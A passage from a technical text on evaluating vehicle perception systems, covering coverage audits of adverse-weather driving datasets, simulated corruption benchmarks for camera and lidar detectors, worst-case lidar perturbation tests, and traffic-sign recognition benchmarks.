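For *ACDC*, Sakaridis and colleagues drove around Switzerland for several days with a small action camera. They selected 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, and annotators labelled each pixel they could identify with one of 19 classes. Each recording has only one adverse condition, and the team kept only the stretches where it was intense. They then drove every route again by day in clear weather, so each image has a clear-weather counterpart. The camera sat in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow,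 so some of the difference in scores between conditions may come from the glass.

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December to record a dataset usually called DENSE, after the project that funded it. The car had ordinary cameras, two lidars, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. The gated camera sends out a laser flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which removes much of the glare from nearby fog. The dataset includes about 5,500 hand-labelled frames from clear weather, 1,000 from light fog, 1,000 from dense fog and 4,000 from snow or rain. It also has 1,500 labelled frames from a fog chamber, with visibility set to 30, 40 and 50 metres.

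### Auditing the coverage

To audit a dataset, the tester crosses the operating conditions with one another and counts the recordings in each cell. Take the shuttle from the previous section and simplify its limits to two kinds of light (day and street-lit night) and three kinds of weather (clear, rain and fog). That gives six cells, and ACDC's labelled images fill them like this:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
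|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Night | 1,006 | 0 | 0 |

Half the cells are empty. Clear daytime images are easy to find in other datasets, but images of rain at night are harder to find. In nuScenes, 19.4% of labelled frames have rain and 11.6% are dark, but the tester can't work out from these shares how often the two occur together. If rain were equally common by day and night, the overlap would be about 2.3%, or some 900 frames from 23 scenes. It could also be zero, so the tester has to count the rainy night frames in the files. *BTSeg* (2023) describes another option, a test set called ACG with 922 images chosen from existing datasets, including combinations such as rain at night.

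A filled cell may still hold the wrong data, because a tag that just says "rain" or "fog" doesn't show whether a frame falls within the shuttle's limits of 10 mm of rain an hour and 150 metres of visibility. In DENSE, light fog means visibility between 100 metres and 1 km, so that category includes conditions on both sides of the shuttle's visibility limit. The fog-chamber frames are all outside the limit.

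Tags also need care because they can be wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the weather and type of scene in BDD100K images, but it was right only about 50 to 60% of the time on average. A classifier with that accuracy would put many recordings in the wrong cell. Bijelic and colleagues had people tag a frame every ten seconds and found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so one tag for a whole drive would often be wrong.

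The next step is to add the situations that matter. Here is an invented audit of the shuttle's own recordings, counting separate encounters:

| | Adult crossing | Cyclist alongside | Child stepping out between parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 2,400 | 900 | 35 |
| Day, rain | 410 | 120 | 4 |
| Day, fog | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Night, clear | 700 | 150 | 2 |
| Night, rain | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| Night, fog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

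Of the 18 cells, five are empty, nine have some data but fewer than 300 encounters, and four reach the 300 that the rule of three requires for a miss rate of 1%. Counting only the empty cells therefore makes the coverage look better than it is.

Counting frames would overstate a dataset's coverage, because the same road user appears in many frames. Waymo Open has 67,000 3D boxes around cyclists, but they belong to only 620 tracked cyclists, or about 108 boxes each.

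For each cell with little or no data, the developer can record more data, stage the situation on a test track, imitate it by altering existing recordings, or exclude it from the operating conditions. If the developer does none of these, the test results should list the cell as untested, because an average over the filled cells would hide the gap.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

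If detectors performed equally well everywhere, gaps in coverage would matter little. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same design on three sets of 30,000 BDD100K images: daytime images, images from other times, and a random mix. The scores are AP in percent, averaged over several IoU limits:

| Trained on | Tested on daytime images | Tested on other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
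| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime detector loses 7 points on the other images, which are mostly dark. Its training data explains only part of that loss, because the detector trained on such images scores 25.3 on them, just 1.7 points higher than the daytime detector. The remaining 5.3 points mostly reflect how much harder those images are. More night images in training would probably recover only a little of the loss, and better headlights or a second sensor might do more.

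Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison between places, training a lidar detector in San Francisco, in two more suburban areas (Phoenix and Mountain View), or in both. Their score is AP weighted by how accurately the detector judges each object's heading:

| Trained in | Vehicles, San Francisco | Vehicles, suburbs | Pedestrians, San Francisco | Pedestrians, suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
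| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

Vehicle detectors score about 7 points lower when trained in the wrong place, whether that is San Francisco or the suburbs. The pedestrian scores are harder to interpret because the suburban training data had only a tenth as many pedestrian labels (210,000 against 2 million). The San Francisco detector falls from 47.6 in San Francisco to 19.9 in the suburbs, but the detector trained in the suburbs scores only 20.6 there, and its shortage of labels makes that a weak baseline. Training on both places raised the suburban score to 25.7, so training on San Francisco alone lowered it by at least 5.8 points. The 18-point gap between the two detectors in San Francisco also reflects both the difference in place and the smaller amount of suburban data.

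Bijelic and colleagues trained detectors on clear weather only and tested them on cars in the remaining DENSE recordings. These are the APs at KITTI's moderate difficulty:

| Sensor | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

Lidar loses more than half its score in dense fog, while the camera and radar scores rise. Bijelic and colleagues warn that traffic may be thinner and cars further apart in bad weather, so fewer cars are hidden behind others and the scenes are easier. That could explain why the camera scores higher even though fog doesn't improve its images. Differences in traffic affect every comparison between real clear-weather and bad-weather recordings, and they can hide a loss as well as exaggerate one. Combining sensors didn't always help.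 A detector that simply joined all the sensor data at the input scored 69.2 in dense fog, 9 points below the camera alone, while Bijelic and colleagues' own design, which gives more weight to sensors whose data carry more information, reached 81.5.

Testing across datasets changes even more things at once. Sakaridis and colleagues took a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear daytime images from mostly German cities, and tested it on ACDC. Its mean IoU over the 19 classes was 38.0%, and its IoU for pavements was 26.2%. The two datasets differ in country and camera as well as weather. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on Cityscapes mislabelled the lower part of their images, possibly because it had learned the bonnet of the car that recorded Cityscapes.

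### Changing only the cameras

Real recordings can't separate the effect of the cameras from everything else, because nobody can drive through the same traffic twice with the cameras in different places. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to record the movements of all road users in 115 scenes of 30 seconds each. They then replayed each scene identically for 14 sets of cameras, or rigs, producing 724,500 images.

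The base rig has eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65-degree field of view. Five variants each change one thing: the cameras' positions, their angles, their field of view (to 90 degrees), or their number (to six or ten). Eight other rigs differ from the base in several ways at once. For example, one has four 120-degree cameras on a sports car, and another has seven cameras on a lorry.

To measure how far apart two rigs are, Bader and colleagues pair up their cameras so that the total difference is as small as possible. The difference between camera *i* on rig A and camera *j* on rig B is

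$$C_{ij} = \lambda_t\,\Delta\text{position} + \lambda_r\,\Delta\text{angle} + \lambda_f\,\Delta\text{field of view}$$

They average this over the pairs and add a term for unequal numbers of cameras, $N_A$ and $N_B$:

$$\text{RigCD} = \alpha\,\bar C + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|N_A - N_B|}{\max(N_A, N_B)}$$

The predicted relative drop in mAP is a constant *K* times this distance. For each detector, they fitted *K*, α and the three weights to the drops measured between the base rig and its variants. For the detector BEVDet, this gave *K* = 0.232, α = 0.679, $\lambda_t$ = 2.43 and $\lambda_f$ = 0.227. With these values, widening the field of view of all eight cameras by 25 degrees gives a predicted drop of 0.232 × 0.679 × 0.227 × 25, or 89%. Moving every camera by half a metre gives 19%, and removing two of the eight cameras without moving the others gives only 2%.

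That last figure does not justify using fewer cameras. The benchmark adjusts its labels to each rig's field of view, and the six-camera rig has 11% fewer labelled objects than the ten-camera one. If removing cameras creates a blind spot, objects in it can drop out of the ground truth, and the detector is not penalized for missing them.

Three of the four detectors that Bader and colleagues tested almost completely stopped working when the field of view changed to one they had not been trained on. The researchers also trained one detector on a mixture of six rigs, with no more data in total than for a single rig, and tested it on three unfamiliar rigs. Its mAP was 38%, 71% and 48% lower than that of detectors trained on those three rigs.

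On the more varied rigs, which weren't used in the fitting, the distance ranked the difficulty of transfers fairly well for three detectors, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 (1 would be a perfect ranking). For the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10. Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight, but the weights multiply quantities in different units, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which term matters most. When they removed one term at a time, the correlation for two detectors fell by about 0.4 without the field-of-view term and barely changed without the position term. Position did matter most for the third detector, PETR.

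The detectors were weak even on their own rigs, with average mAPs between 0.09 and 0.16, and the simulation leaves out lens distortion and other hardware differences, so the percentages may not apply to a production system. The result still weakens any claim based on data from another vehicle. Two small electric cars with identical sensor layouts recorded all of nuScenes. A good score on their images is weak evidence that a detector will work on a shuttle with wider lenses and cameras mounted a metre higher. To show that it does, the developer needs recordings from the shuttle itself.

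### Labelling what the annotator cannot see

Fog can hide objects from human annotators as well as from detectors. If an annotator can't see a cyclist, she leaves him out, and the score then favours the worse detector, because finding the cyclist counts as a false alarm and missing him has no penalty. Sakaridis and colleagues criticize BDD100K's pixel labels for this reason, saying that they contain errors because the annotators treated dark images the same way as clear ones.

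ACDC used two stages to label its bad-weather images. An annotator first labels the image on its own and leaves unclear pixels blank. The annotator then uses the matching clear-weather image and the original video to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Pixels that remain unclear don't count in the score. A separate mask records every pixel whose label changed between the stages, which shows where the bad-weather image alone was not enough to label correctly. A tester can use the mask to check whether a model's confidence is low in those places. Labeling took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set.

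The clear image helps most with fixed objects, such as kerbs and signposts. It can't show a pedestrian who was there only on the foggy day, so the annotator has to rely on the video, where she may become visible a moment later. The two images also match only approximately, because they were paired by GPS position.

Other sensors can fill some of the gaps. At night, lidar can reveal a pedestrian who is invisible to the camera, but it is much less useful in fog. Bijelic and colleagues found that it reached no further than 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. These limits affect test results because the usual scoring rules leave out objects that the sensors missed. Caesar and colleagues label only objects hit by at least one lidar or radar point, and Sun and colleagues' 3D scores exclude objects without lidar points. These rules are fair to a lidar detector, which can't find what its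 sensor didn't record. But a safety test should count a pedestrian as missed even if the laser didn't reach her, because a car can still hit her.

It is therefore better to take the ground truth from something other than the sensor under test. A thermal or gated camera can help in fog, and a test dummy can carry a satellite receiver. In a fog chamber, the testers know where everything is because they put it there, and they can record the scene before adding the fog.

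### Rare cases and controlled severity

Some cells will stay nearly empty however long the team drives. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so a team would have to drive for about 10,000 hours to record one hour of it. If a vehicle meets one crossing pedestrian every ten minutes, recording 300 encounters in thick fog would require 50 hours of fog, and therefore about 500,000 hours of driving. Driving where fog is common reduces this a great deal, but even 10,000 km in the northern European winter produced only about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog.

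Researchers also can't increase the severity of real weather in steps while keeping the traffic the same. A street in heavy rain has different pedestrians from the same street in drizzle, and some of them carry umbrellas. This makes it hard to plot a detector's score against severity or to find the point at which the shuttle should stop. The fog chamber offers control, but only at three densities, all thick. Researchers therefore also alter existing recordings by computer, as in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, and use recordings of real bad weather as a check. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, evaluates its detector on KITTI-C and then on DENSE, without training it on any DENSE data.

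## Adding weather, sensor faults and noise to road data

A corruption is a deliberate alteration of test data that imitates weather, a sensor fault, blur or noise. A corruption benchmark consists of altered copies of a labelled dataset's test images or lidar scans. The traffic, labels and cameras stay the same, so any drop from the score on the original data comes from the alteration. The labels still include people hidden by the added fog, because the annotators labelled the clear images.

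The method comes from image classification. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. The same year, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues extended the method to object detection, using Cityscapes street scenes among other images. Lidar data needed different corruptions because point clouds have no pixels to blur. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) criticized two earlier collections for having only 7 and 15 corruptions, and built a benchmark for lidar detectors in traffic. In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues covered both cameras and lidar in KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

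### Adding fog to a camera image

Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight from elsewhere into it. The standard model of atmospheric scattering describes both effects:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1-t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the brightness of pixel *x* in the clear image, $I(x)$ is its brightness in fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object in metres and *A* is the brightness of the fog. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is $t(x)$, and β sets how quickly that share falls with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which *t* falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility.

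1. Find the distance for every pixel, from lidar, a pair of cameras or software that estimates depth.
2. Choose a visibility and compute β. For the shuttle's limit of 150 metres, β is 0.02.
3. Compute *t* for every pixel. It is 55% at 30 metres and 14% at 100.
4. Estimate *A*, for example from the brightest part of the sky.
5. Blend each pixel with the fog using the formula.

Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the pavement right behind her has 120, and the fog has 200. In the clear image, the coat and pavement differ by 80. If visibility is 150 metres and she is 30 metres from the camera, the fog changes their values to 112 and 156, a difference of 44. At 100 metres, the values become 178 and 189, a difference of only 11. If visibility were 50 metres, the difference at 30 metres would be 13.

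Fog made this way has a severity in metres, so a tester can compare it with the operating conditions. The fog in ImageNet-C, by contrast, is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph without regard to distance, so a pedestrian at 80 metres fades no more than one at 10. Song and colleagues point out that severity in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C runs from 1 to 5 and is not calibrated to physical measures such as visibility or snowfall. A tester therefore cannot tell whether the shuttle's 150 metres corresponds to level 2 or level 4.

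Even the distance-based formula is a simplification. It assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and evenly lit by daylight, so it can't reproduce the glow that headlights create in fog at night. It also leaves out water on the lens.

### Removing beams and adding snow to a lidar scan

A spinning lidar has a column of lasers, and each one sweeps a ring around the car. To imitate a damaged or cheaper lidar, a program groups the points by laser and deletes some of the groups. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) cut the nuScenes lidar from 32 lasers to 16, 8, 4 and 1. They also narrowed its field of view from 360 degrees to as little as 90, and removed up to five of the six cameras.

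The 32 beams cover about 40 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart. A person 1.7 metres tall spans 4.9 degrees at 20 metres, enough for three or four beams to hit them. With 8 evenly spaced beams, usually one does. With 4, about half of all pedestrians at that distance get no points.

nuScenes leaves out objects that have no lidar or radar points. If a tester deletes lidar beams and then recounts the points, some pedestrians can drop out of the ground truth, and the score then rises because the sensor got worse. The tester should keep the original list of objects.

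Snow is harder to imitate because it both removes points and adds false ones. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how flakes absorb and scatter the laser beam and fill the scan with noise from their own reflections. A typical simulation places random flakes along each beam. If a flake near the sensor returns a stronger echo than the car behind it, the program replaces the point on the car with one in mid-air. Otherwise, it weakens the car's echo and deletes the point if the echo is too faint for the sensor to detect.

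### The driving benchmarks

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C draw on the same list of 27 corruptions. Four imitate weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight). Ten imitate sensor problems, such as missing lidar points, interference from other lidars, a narrower field of view, or random noise in points or pixels. Three concern motion, including errors in the software's correction for the car's own movement. Eight alter individual objects, for example by stretching or rotating them, and two misalign the camera and lidar data in space or time. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the full list produces 135 altered copies of a test set. According to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, nuScenes-C is scored mainly with mAP and NDS over ten classes. KITTI-C results usually give the AP for cars.

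Three other benchmarks appear often. Robo3D alters only lidar data. RoboBEV alters only camera images, to test models that merge images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that corrupts both lidar and camera data in nuScenes, for testing detectors that combine the two.

| | Data | What it alters | Severities | Tasks |
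|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, nuScenes-C | KITTI, nuScenes | Camera and lidar, 27 corruptions | 5 | 3D detection |
| Robo3D | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | Lidar, 8 corruptions, including fog, snow, wet ground and missing beams | 3 | 3D detection, segmentation |
| RoboBEV | nuScenes | Cameras, 8 corruptions, including darkness, snow, crashed cameras and lost frames | 3 | Bird's-eye-view detection, segmentation and related tasks |
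| *MultiCorrupt* | nuScenes | Camera and lidar, 10 corruptions, including weather and misalignment | 3 | 3D detection with both sensors |

Researchers often change these lists. A study by He and colleagues uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C. *RESBev* follows RoboBEV's procedure but tests seven natural corruptions and three deliberate attacks. Its severities were also set so that scores would not fall too far. This makes it easier to tell detectors apart, but it means "severe" partly reflects how much the detectors can tolerate rather than how bad the weather can get. Two papers that both report results "on KITTI-C", or both "following RoboBEV", may therefore have used different tests.

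### Results for cameras, lidar and both

The table below combines results from two 2026 papers. The first six rows show mAP on nuScenes-C from Song and colleagues, whose own detector is RoboDistill. The corrupted score in those rows is the mean of the four weather results, each averaged over five severities. The last four rows show AP for cars on KITTI at moderate difficulty, from Han, Shen and colleagues. Their paper, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, used a single set of scans that mixed six corruptions, all at severity 4 of 5.

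| Detector | Sensors | Corruptions in training | Clean | Corrupted | Lowest score for one corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | None | 41.7 | 26.3 | 5.7 (snow) |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | None | 59.3 | 52.5 | 11.0 (motion correction) |
| TransFusion | Both | None | 67.5 | 59.4 | 53.7 (fog; weather only) |
| RoboDistill | Cameras | Images | 53.3 | 51.3 | 47.4 (moving objects) |
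| RoboDistill | Lidar | Images | 65.1 | 64.5 | 47.3 (narrower field of view) |
| RoboDistill | Both | Images | 70.5 | 68.6 | 47.3 (narrower field of view) |
| PointRCNN | Lidar | None | 80.7 | 61.0 | – |
| PointRCNN, retrained | Lidar | Lidar scans | 80.0 | 64.7 | – |
| SECOND | Lidar | None | 81.6 | 62.2 | – |
| SECOND, retrained | Lidar | Lidar scans | 78.0 | 67.8 | – |

Among the detectors trained only on clean data, BEVFormer, the camera detector, had the most trouble with snow and random pixel noise, which cut its score to between 14 and 23. Snow barely affected CenterPoint, the lidar detector, but fog cut its score by a quarter, and narrowing the lidar's field of view cut it to 20.8. TransFusion, which uses both sensors, lost about 12 points in strong sunlight, while CenterPoint lost 5 and BEVFormer lost none. The detectors have different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the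 effect of combining sensors, but it does show that adding a camera doesn't guarantee that a detector will fall back on it when the lidar has problems.

RoboDistill is a cleaner example because Song and colleagues tested it with each sensor alone and with both. When the lidar's field of view narrowed, the lidar-only version scored 47.33 and the version with both sensors scored 47.34, even though the cameras still covered the whole surroundings. The camera-only version scored 53.3 on clean images, so in this test the car would have done better without its lidar.

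The table omits RoboDistill's scores for errors in motion correction because they look like a copying mistake. They are identical to two decimal places on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, even though the two benchmarks use different metrics and data.

Han and colleagues also split their results by distance on ONCE, another driving dataset. For cars within 30 metres, the original SECOND's AP fell from 85.2 to 55.3, a relative drop of 35%. For cars beyond 50 metres, it fell from 54.0 to 21.2, or 61%. Distant cars have few lidar points, so losing or displacing some of them does more harm.

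### Which comparisons are fair

The safest comparison is between one detector's clean and corrupted scores on the same frames. Two detectors can also be compared if the corruptions, severities, scoring and training exposure match. In the table, the first three rows can be compared with one another, as can the original PointRCNN and SECOND. The table doesn't show that the original SECOND (62.2) is more robust than TransFusion (59.4), because the first figure covers only cars on KITTI and the second covers ten classes on nuScenes.

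Scores also differ depending on whether a paper averages over severities. Suppose a detector scores 78, 74, 66, 52 and 30 at the five levels. A paper that follows the usual KITTI-C procedure will report 60, while one that tests only at severity 4 will report 52. Han and colleagues introduce another difference by computing AP once over all the corrupted scans in their mixed set, instead of averaging a separate AP for each corruption. All boxes then share one ranking by confidence, so many confident false alarms in the snowy scans can also lower the precision for correct detections in the rainy ones.

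Their results show how the relative drop can exaggerate a gain in robustness. They built a smaller version of SECOND and trained it on corrupted scans. For pedestrians on KITTI, the corrupted score rose by only 0.8 points, from 36.9 to 37.7. But the relative drop shrank from 28% to 16%, mostly because the clean score fell from 51.2 to 45.0.

### Training on the corruptions in the test

RoboDistill's small losses in bad weather have a likely explanation. Before training the detector, Song and colleagues trained its image network to restore clean pictures from corrupted ones, using the full list of corruptions from the benchmark on which they later tested it. They also published a comparison that shows how much this stage matters. These are APs for cars on KITTI-C, with and without it:

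| | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra stage | 87.0 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 83.2 |
| With the extra stage | 88.1 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The stage added only about 1 point on clean data but 27.5 in snow and 30 in rain. It also showed the network many ordinary driving images, so the corruptions may not have caused the whole gain. But if those images were the main cause, the clean score should have risen more.

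Training a detector on corrupted data is sensible, but using the same software to generate the test data is a problem. The network can learn what that program's snowflakes look like, in which case its score doesn't measure how well it will handle snow that looks different. Han and colleagues trained and tested with the same six corruptions at the same severity, and they say that performance in real bad weather remains untested.

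Their results also show that such training helps least at long range. Retraining the full-size SECOND on corrupted scans raised its AP on corrupted ONCE data by 17 points within 30 metres but by only 4.4 points beyond 50 metres. Training can teach a detector to cope with noise, but it can't restore points missing from the scan.

Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on clean nuScenes data and keeping every corruption for the test. *RESBev* trains on randomly chosen corruptions and reports separate results for corruptions seen and not seen in training. For that split to be informative, the held-out corruptions should differ in kind from the training ones. A detector trained on one type of random pixel noise has in effect been trained on most others, so the tester should hold out all the noise or all the weather, not just one type from each group.

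### Whether simulated damage resembles real damage

The main objection to these benchmarks is that a program imitates only the effects somebody thought to include. Wang and colleagues give snow as an example. Ice, meltwater or packed snow can block a sensor, and parked cars may be white mounds that no longer look like cars, but a program that adds flakes to a clear scene reproduces neither effect.

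*S2R-Bench* compares simulated and recorded damage to sensor data. The recordings come from about 700 km of driving in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, with a camera, a lidar and two radars that also measure height. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds. The recorded problems include 2,206 frames of light snow, 1,198 of moderate snow, 1,604 of fog and 600 of strong light. Speed bumps also shifted the lidar points relative to the image, tunnels changed the density of the points, and moving between warm and cold air fogged the camera.

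Wang and colleagues then took clean sequences from the same car and altered them with four existing toolkits, including those behind KITTI-C, Robo3D and *MultiCorrupt*. The simulated scenes looked noticeably different from the recorded ones. In the recorded snow, flakes filled the lidar scan with noise but affected the radars much less. Wang and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks can't assess robustness in real conditions, but they also say their own experiments confirm that simulation-based methods work in practice. Both claims can be true if the first is about testing and the second is about training. Training on simulated snow may help a detector on a snowy road even if its score on simulated snow doesn't predict how well it will do there.

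The altered data, however, came from just eight clean sequences totaling less than three minutes of driving, and the recorded snow and fog came from other drives. If a detector scores differently on the two sets, the cause could be unrealistic simulated snow or different traffic. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record the same staged scene in clear weather and in snow, then simulate snow on the clear recording.

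Existing results show that tests in real and simulated fog can disagree. In the DENSE recordings, dense real fog lowered the lidar detector's score by 56% and didn't lower the camera detector's score. In nuScenes-C, simulated fog lowered the score of the lidar-based CenterPoint by 26% and that of the camera-based BEVFormer by 21%. The detectors and the traffic also differ between the two datasets, and the simulated severity levels aren't tied to visibility distances, so a tester can't choose the level that matches the real fog and check whether the results agree.

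Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, make a related criticism of the severity scales. They applied 59 alterations at five levels each to 5,000 everyday photographs and measured how far each one changed the picture. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

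where MSE is the mean squared difference in pixel values. A higher value means the picture is closer to the original.

The levels were uneven even within the ImageNet-C family. Altering the colour saturation at level 3 changed the picture less than at level 2 (a PSNR of 22.9 decibels against 20.8, where higher means less change). Level 3 of an alteration could be barely measurable in one toolkit and severe in another. The measures also rank some alterations differently. The lightest fog altered the picture more than the heaviest defocus blur by PSNR (13.9 against 20.7), but less by LPIPS (0.21 against 0.53), which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. A plausible reason is that fog changes the brightness of nearly every pixel but leaves most shapes in place, while blur distorts shapes but changes the brightness of most pixels only slightly.

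Becker and colleagues also object to grouping corruptions by appearance alone. They sort each one by its visible effect and by its source: the surroundings, the lens and sensor, the image-processing software, or the electronics that transfer the data. The source matters because it affects, for example, the kind of blur. A badly focused lens blurs objects according to their distance, movement blurs them along its direction, and noise-reduction software may smooth the whole picture evenly. A detector that handles the blur in a benchmark can still fail on another kind. When Becker and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv10, simulations of real camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the conventional corruptions didn't.

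Some corruptions can also penalize correct detections. For example, one warps the image without moving the labels, so a detector can lose points for putting a box exactly where the object now is.

These measurements show how much a picture changed, and Becker and colleagues warn against using them to measure how much harder detection became. The measurements also require a clean copy of the same image, which is never available for images taken in real fog. Testers can instead check whether several detectors rank in the same order on simulated and recorded weather of similar visibility. If they do, simulated data can help choose between designs and find the severity at which scores drop sharply. The recall claimed for the shuttle in fog should still be measured on recorded fog.

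### From average damage to the worst case

Corruption benchmarks average over alterations chosen in advance, with their details usually left to chance. A worst-case test instead searches for the alteration that does the most harm within a permitted size. If $S$ is the detector's score, *x* the clean data, $c_1$ to $c_N$ the corruptions, δ a change to the data and ε its permitted size, the two results are

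$$\text{average case: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(c_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} S(x+\delta).$$

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran worst-case tests on two older and two newer lidar detectors. The computer could add, remove or move points in recorded scans from nuScenes and Waymo Open. These are the relative drops in AP on nuScenes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists:

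| | Clean mAP, all classes | Points added | Points removed | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 37% | 18% | 24% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 55% | 41% | 39% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 22% | 32% | 86% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 32% | 35% | 82% |

FocalFormer3D had the best score on clean data but lost four fifths of its AP on these road users when points moved. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, which divide space into small cubes, were the most sensitive to movement. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group the points into vertical columns, so small shifts affect them less, but added points harmed them more. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that the finer-grained detectors memorize typical point patterns, though they did not test this directly.

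For comparison, random displacement of the points in nuScenes-C lowered CenterPoint's mAP by at most 23%. The two studies differ in the size of the displacement and the classes, so the comparison is rough. A likely reason for the gap is that random errors in many points tend to cancel out, while a search can move every point in the direction that most harms detection.

AP alone measures only part of the damage. Moving points lowered FocalFormer3D's AP for cars by 39% but its average confidence by 59%, which matters to a vehicle with a fixed confidence threshold. Chandorkar and colleagues therefore also counted lost objects, which the detector found in the clean scan but misclassified or gave a confidence below 0.15 in the altered one. When points moved, the average loss across the four detectors was 70%. Most of the errors were missed objects rather than false alarms. For the cars and people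 still detected, estimates of heading worsened more than those of position or size, and a planner uses heading to predict where a road user will go.

Being close to the sensor protected objects less in the worst-case tests than it did against ordinary corruptions. In Han and colleagues' tests of ordinary corruptions, nearby cars kept far more of their score than distant ones. In most of the worst-case tests, objects within 20 metres also fared better than those between 35 and 50 metres away, but when the search moved points, nearby objects were about as vulnerable as distant ones. Denser scans didn't reliably help either. Moving points reduced CenterPoint's AP for cars by 91% on Waymo Open, which has denser scans, and by 66% on nuScenes. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, since Waymo Open requires boxes to overlap closely while nuScenes only compares their centres.

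The severe results came from methods that use the detector's internal workings. A fifth method, which could only observe the detector's output, lowered AP by at most 2.6% on nuScenes. Chandorkar and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness to such attacks, but a better search might still find a larger drop, because the minimum in the formula can be lower than the lowest score anyone has found.

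## Testing signs, lane markings and unfamiliar objects

A faded stop sign, a mattress on the road or a tyre mark that looks like a lane line changes only a small part of the scene, whereas fog and missing lidar beams affect all of it. Such small changes barely affect an average score over a dataset, so they need their own tests, in which the tester knows what is unusual and by how much.

### A benchmark that looked solved in 2011

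For years, researchers compared sign classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which began as a competition in 2011. The competition's website describes the task as naming the sign in a single image, with more than 40 classes and more than 50,000 images. Dan Cireşan and colleagues won the final by classifying 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, with about 68 errors. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%.

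The GTSRB task was much easier than reading signs from a moving car, because each image had already been cropped around a sign. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review, notes that the sign fills most of the image, so the software only has to name its class. A car has to find the sign first, and a 60-centimetre sign 50 metres away is about 14 pixels wide in a front camera like those on the nuScenes cars. GTSRB contains crops nearly that small, but each is centred on a sign. Its companion set for detection had 900 street images and sorted the signs into only four categories.

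The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. GTSRB has 30 frames of each physical sign, taken as the car approached, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs, or about ten per class. Ten signs can't represent all the ways a sign can fade, rust or be hidden by a branch. All the signs were in Germany, and a classifier with 43 possible answers has to choose one of them even for an Iranian sign it has never seen.

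### TS-1M and its four tests

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) merges GTSRB with many other public collections into TS-1M, which has 454 classes and 1,267,558 images. About 293,000 of these are copies of other images that were rotated, recoloured, blurred or given added noise, leaving about 975,000 originals. Each original and its copies go into the same set, either training or test. That rule alone doesn't keep separate frames of the same physical sign together, so some test signs may also appear in training.

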